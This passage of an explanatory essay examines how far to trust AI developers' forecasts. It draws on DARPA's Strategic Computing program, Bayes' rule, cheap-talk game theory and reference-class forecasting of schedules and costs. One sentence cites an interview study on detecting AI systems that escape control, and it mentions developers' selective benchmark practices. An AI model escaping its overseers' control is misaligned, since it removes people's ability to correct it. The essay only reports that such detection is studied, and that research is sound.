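Kahn's 1982 proposal responded to Japan's Fifth Generation program, a national effort to build intelligent computers, but by May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat in the plan. DARPA presented Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after Reagan's missile-defense speech, and Cooper later claimed to have named both programs. Roland and Shiman found no evidence for the common suspicion that one was a front for the other.

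The table compares the program's main targets with its results. An expert system is software that follows rules drawn from human specialists, and a gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations per second.

| Part of the program | Target set in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vehicle | Cross 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back | DARPA canceled it. Later research vehicles beat anything from 1983 but could not do this. |
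| Pilot's assistant | Help with everything from navigation to battle tactics, as events happened | DARPA canceled it after it had produced some useful components |
| Naval battle planning | Interpret enemy movements, propose and simulate strikes, write the orders | The Navy was using two planning systems by the late 1980s |
| General-purpose expert system | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second (existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second) | Never delivered |
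| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a very noisy place | By 1989, 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, or 30,000 words after adapting to one speaker. Noise was still a problem. |
| Parallel computers, which split work among many processors | One gigaflop by 1992 | 8.6 gigaflops in May 1991 |

Roland and Shiman conclude that the speech and language work met or exceeded its goals, which is generous given the trouble with noise. The hardware also missed one of the May draft's more ambitious targets, a trillion operations a second for signal processing by 1990.

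The program's best advertisement was DART, a planning tool added later that helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. According to *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the book, Victor Reis, a former DARPA director and so not a neutral judge, claimed that within a few months DART had repaid all of the agency's AI spending over 30 years.

DARPA never announced that the original goal had failed. From the late 1980s it moved the work into a new program for "high performance computing", aimed at scientific problems that needed very fast machines, and Congress did not ask for an accounting. When the historians asked veterans of the program to name one document that readers could take at face value, they could not think of any. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, blame the broken promises for an "AI winter", a period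 when the Pentagon and other funders avoided large investments in the field. They fear that overpromising could cause another.

The historians and their reviewer disagree about why the program fell short. Roland and Shiman emphasize management. They say DARPA changed its plans and managers so often that the parts never came together in one system, and contractors waited for components that did not arrive. *ARPA and SCI* blames the state of the science. It argues that expert systems could not scale to the number of rules they needed, however well DARPA managed them, and that the AI methods of the time could not make use of much faster computers.

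The review's explanation seems stronger, because the parallel computers had the same managers and suffered the same budget cuts in 1986 and 1987, yet beat their target. It also points to the most important difference between Strategic Computing and AI today. In the 1980s the expert systems did not improve even though the computers did, whereas today's models improve as developers train them with more computing power. DARPA's failure with expert systems is therefore a poor guide to whether the models will keep getting better.

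The robot vehicle may be a better guide to how long a working product takes to develop. *ARPA and SCI* traces Waymo back to DARPA's research vehicles through the driverless-car races that the agency later sponsored. DARPA's plan ran to 1993, and driverless cars did not carry the public in large numbers until about 30 years later.

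## How much weight to give a developer's forecast

Suppose an AI developer forecasts that by the end of the year its models will do most of a bookkeeper's work. The company has reason to say this whether or not it is true, but it also knows its models better than almost anyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, takes account of both facts. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

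odds after the forecast = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the company's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the company would have said the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the statement should not change anyone's mind about the claim.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method. A reader gives the claim a 30 percent chance before seeing the forecast, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The reader thinks the company would make this forecast with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.64, or a probability of about 39 percent.

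An independent tester who has tried the models would be less likely to make a false forecast. The table uses assumed probabilities of 0.8 that the tester would make the forecast if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false.

| What the reader hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 30 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the forecast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39 percent |
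| The tester makes the forecast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63 percent |
| Both make it, independently | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 72 percent |
| The developer says nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 percent |

A developer's silence is stronger evidence than its forecast, because a company with good news would rarely keep quiet. Silence is easy to overlook, so it helps to check whether a company has stopped repeating a forecast.

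The 0.6 is the hardest figure to estimate, and the best guide is what the company said before its past failures. Elon Musk predicted superhuman AI for 2025 and then for 2026. If he now predicts it for 2027, that should barely change a reader's view.

The starting probability matters even more. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published a study that tried to estimate one for AGI without relying on anyone's claims. It begins with Laplace's rule, under which an event that has not happened in n trials has a chance of m / (n + m + 1) of happening within the next m trials. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / 81, or 20 percent. If the count starts in 2012, when the current approach to AI took off, there were eight failures and the chance is 64 percent. The study found severe problems with the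 plain rule and replaced it with a family of related rules, using common sense and reference classes to choose among them.

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a probability estimate of 20 percent to 27 percent, and one of 64 percent to 73 percent. Two readers who started with different estimates would still disagree after hearing the developer's forecast.

### Ten statements with one motive

AI executives read the same results, talk to one another and need the same investors, so they will tend to be wrong together. If ten of them made the same forecast, it would therefore be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.5 for each one, which would multiply them by 58 in total and raise a probability of 30 percent to 96 percent.

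Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ,

equivalent number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

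With a correlation of 0.5, ten statements count as much as 1.8 independent ones and raise a 30 percent probability to about 47 percent. A thousand statements would count as much as just under two independent ones.

A developer's spending on data centers may not be separate evidence for its forecast, even though the company is risking real money. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, partly for its independence. But it also notes that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other, and that a company may spend mainly because it fears falling behind. Both points count against the high rating. RAND disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under human direction.

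### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, even if they are false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more and wants something different.

In a standard version of their model, the share of a job that a new AI model can do is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The developer knows the true share, but the investor doesn't. The investor wants to act on the true share, while the developer wants the investor to act on the true share plus b, the developer's bias. The investor knows about this bias. An exact figure can't be credible, because if the investor believed exact figures, the developer would add b to each one.

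Sobel and Crawford proved that the developer can credibly report only which of several ranges the true share falls in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives where the ranges begin and end:

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b.

With a bias of 0.1, the developer's report can distinguish at most two ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The investor acts on the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true share is exactly 0.3, the developer would like the investor to act on 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the true share is higher, it prefers to report the higher range.

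The optimistic message therefore covers 70 percent of the possibilities and means only that the model is not among the worst. The pessimistic message is rarer and more precise. If the bias is 0.25 or more, nothing the developer says is informative. In the extreme case, the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. A company that will fail without new investment is close to this case. Every company in that position would claim success, so the claim gives almost no information.

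A speaker who cares only about making a sale can still give useful information by comparing options. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and the buyer will buy at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which product is better. Hearing the truth raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. OpenAI's report that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of one kind of research task and 25 percent of another is a similar comparison. A reader can trust the ranking of the two tasks more than the percentages themselves. Wolitzky warns that the result may be fragile, and a slightly higher profit on one product could be enough to overturn it.

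*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) examines when a second expert's opinion is useful, assuming that both experts know the same facts and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener learns no more than from the less biased expert alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, the listener gains from hearing both, unless both are extremists. By this reasoning, someone who has heard OpenAI's forecast of AI progress learns little from Anthropic's, and would do better to consult a critic who is open to persuasion.

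### Adjusting a date

Reference-class forecasting adjusts a forecast date by how far similar projects slipped. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), by consultants at Oxford Global Projects, compares how long 200 nuclear projects took with their schedules at the decision to build. Half of the projects took at most 40 percent longer than planned, and four-fifths took at most 104 percent longer.

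In October 2025 OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, 29 months away. If the schedule slipped as nuclear projects' schedules do, OpenAI would have an even chance of reaching the target by about March 2029 (29 × 1.4 = 41 months) and a four-in-five chance by about September 2030 (29 × 2.04 = 59 months).

This calculation leaves out projects that were never finished, because the consultants counted only those that were complete or nearly so. If one in five such targets is never met, the chance of success by September 2030 falls from 80 percent to 64 percent. The comparison with nuclear construction is also loose. OpenAI met its previous research goal, the automated intern, on time, and a reader who relied only on that case would not adjust the March 2028 date. That is only one case, but it is much more similar to the current goal than nuclear construction is.

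The study's sponsor also had a stake in the result. The Swiss energy foundation that commissioned it had already called for a larger safety margin on the country's nuclear waste costs, and the consultants concluded that the official margins were too small. Their data may be sound, but an outside view can still be influenced by whoever commissions it.

### Mixing two classes for a cost

When two classes both seem relevant, a forecaster can give each a weight. For any size of overrun,

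share of projects within it = w × share in class A + (1 − w) × share in class B.

Suppose a developer expects a data center to cost $10 billion. One could compare it with ordinary construction, such as the British roads that Flyvbjerg studied, or with nuclear projects, which are large and technically demanding and have few close precedents. Roads need a reserve of 15 percent for an even chance of staying within budget, 32 percent for a four-in-five chance and 45 percent for a nine-in-ten chance. Nuclear projects need 67 percent for an even chance and 202 percent for a four-in-five chance.

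With equal weights on roads and nuclear projects, a reserve of about 98 percent gives a four-in-five chance of covering the overrun. Nearly all roads and 60 percent of nuclear projects stayed within that overrun, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The other mixtures in the table are interpolated between the published points.

| Weight on nuclear projects | Budget for an even chance | Budget for a four-in-five chance |
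|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $11.5 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 25 percent | about $12 billion | about $15 billion |
| 50 percent | about $12.6 billion | about $20 billion |
| 75 percent | about $14 billion | about $28 billion |
| 100 percent | $16.7 billion | $30.2 billion |

The weights matter far more to a cautious buyer. Raising the nuclear weight from 25 to 50 percent adds roughly $0.6 billion to the even-chance budget and nearly $5 billion to the safer budget. A forecaster who can't defend one weight should publish the whole table. Averaging the two reserves is also a mistake, because for an even chance the average of 15 and 67 percent is 41 percent, while a 26 percent reserve is enough under the mixture.

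A forecaster can also let an algorithm choose the reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) tests algorithms that rank companies by their similarity on several measures and build a separate reference class for each company. This might suit revenue forecasts, although few companies have grown like Anthropic.

Statistical tests are of limited help when there are few projects to compare. The nuclear consultants found that stores for high-level waste overran by a median of 40 percent and stores for less dangerous waste by 73 percent. They pooled the two groups because the difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only 11 projects, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

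### Advice for five kinds of claim

The weight a demonstrated result deserves depends mainly on who ran the test and whether outsiders can repeat it. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to RAND, the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of one model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. Outside evaluators often get lower scores than developers report.

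Staged behavior is also a problem. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study about detecting AI systems that escape control, one practitioner cited a social network marketed as only for AI agents. Later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts. By contrast, readers need almost no trust in the source of a mathematical proof, because mathematicians can check it regardless of the developer's motive.

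For a near-term forecast, a reader should extend the measured trend and adjust the result only slightly toward the developer's forecast. The range should be wider on the upper side, because recent extrapolations of AI progress were too low when progress accelerated. RAND rates trends in computing power as highly robust, but the continued link between more computing and better models as only medium. Some trends hold because companies aim for them. Gordon Moore said that his observation about the steady improvement of computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

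A company largely controls when it releases a product, but not when customers change how they work. These need separate forecasts, with a larger margin for error on the second. Early users can also misjudge how much a product helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had actually been 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

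Given developers' record, the adjustment should be largest for cost forecasts. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues cite an average overrun of 73 percent for information technology projects, against 40 percent for rail. The AI developers' overruns were smaller, but those figures cover only a single year.

Developers' forecasts about society, such as those of jobs or economic growth, deserve about as much weight as anyone else's, because developers have no special knowledge of how quickly employers, courts and voters will respond. RAND rates the robustness of economic forecasts as low. It cites a large survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all human labor to be automated until 2116. The second date was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, so these opinions are too unstable to support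 a precise date.

### Remedies, and what they cost

The best evidence that any remedy improves forecasts comes from British public works. In 2003 the Treasury made reference-class forecasting mandatory for large projects, which required planners to raise their estimates in line with past overruns. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun then fell from 38 percent to 5 percent.

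The comparison is imperfect because the government no longer had the records of the older projects. Park instead compared the average from an earlier Treasury review of large public procurements with a newer sample of transport projects. The forecasts improved, but the projects may not have become any cheaper. A project that costs 138 against an estimate of 100 overruns by 38 percent. Had officials raised the estimate to 131, the same project would have overrun by 5 percent.

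Park's result also bears on a disagreement between the method's two main proponents. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates, while Kahneman thought it would work even against deliberate understatement if an independent agency checked the figures. The British result favors Kahneman, which is encouraging for anyone judging forecasts from people with a commercial interest in them.

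The method has drawbacks. Planners who know that officials will add 40 percent can lower their estimates to compensate, and managers with a generous reserve tend to spend it. Academic support is also weaker than it appears. Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favored the method, but one of the best known, *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*, used data from a single construction project. Some critics argue that overruns come mostly from complexity and honest error. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of one budgeting process, concludes that attempts to remove bias outright are futile.

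Fixed baselines make this kind of scoring possible because sponsors publish their original cost, date and performance estimates and cannot quietly replace them. Little direct evidence shows that a baseline alone improves the next forecast, but Park could not have measured an overrun without one. The drawback is that a justified change of plan looks like a failure on paper. Publishing the old and new figures side by side would solve most of that problem. AI developers would also have to define terms such as AGI in advance, which they have been reluctant to do.

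Independent estimates avoid the developer's motive to sell, but the cost offices that reviewed SDI still corrected too little for optimism. RAND recommends that people outside the AI companies test the most influential AI forecasting models, which hardly anyone has tried to reproduce. An outside estimator needs money, skilled staff and the sponsor's cooperation. The Congressional Budget Office lacked that cooperation when it estimated Golden Dome's cost.

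**Access to evidence** can let outsiders correct a claim instead of only doubting it. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR found an error that nobody could have found from the public report. This corrected one forecaster's statement but does not show that its later forecasts improved. Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a well-informed and sophisticated listener may learn enough from a single interested party if the information is verifiable, because the listener knows what the party could have shown and can treat an omission as bad news. Listeners who know less may be misled even when several parties compete to inform them.

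Redactions weaken that inference, because a company may hide a result for reasons unrelated to whether it is favorable. If Anthropic is right that its evidence would speed up other developers, full publication would have a safety downside, and confidential review by an outsider is a reasonable compromise.

If internal dissent had been published, officials who had heard only Edward Teller on the X-ray laser would also have seen Roy Woodruff's unsent letters about it. The theoretical case for publishing dissent is strong. Krishna and Morgan (2001) found that when experts with opposing biases can rebut each other, the debate may bring out everything they know. Evidence from practice is mostly anecdotal. The public argument over SDI's beam weapons corrected some figures, but only after years of spending. Employees who dissent can also lose their careers, and a company that must publish dissent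 may stop hiring people who disagree.

**Stakes on accuracy** give the forecaster something to lose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying has no direct consequences for the speaker, to disclosures that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify. Most real statements fall between the two. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied speakers who use both cheap talk and a channel where misreporting has consequences for them. An AI company also has two channels, its executives' interviews and its filings with securities regulators. Where the two differ, the filing deserves more weight.

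The evidence that stakes help is indirect. It comes mainly from the weapons contractors of the 1950s, who missed their forecasts by less where the military punished failure. A company that fears lawsuits may also stop giving dates. Rewarding forecasters for a reputation for accuracy can backfire too. Krishna and Morgan cite work by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which experts who speak in turn ignore what they privately know and repeat earlier speakers, because they want to appear correct. Listeners would then learn little more from several forecasts than from the first.
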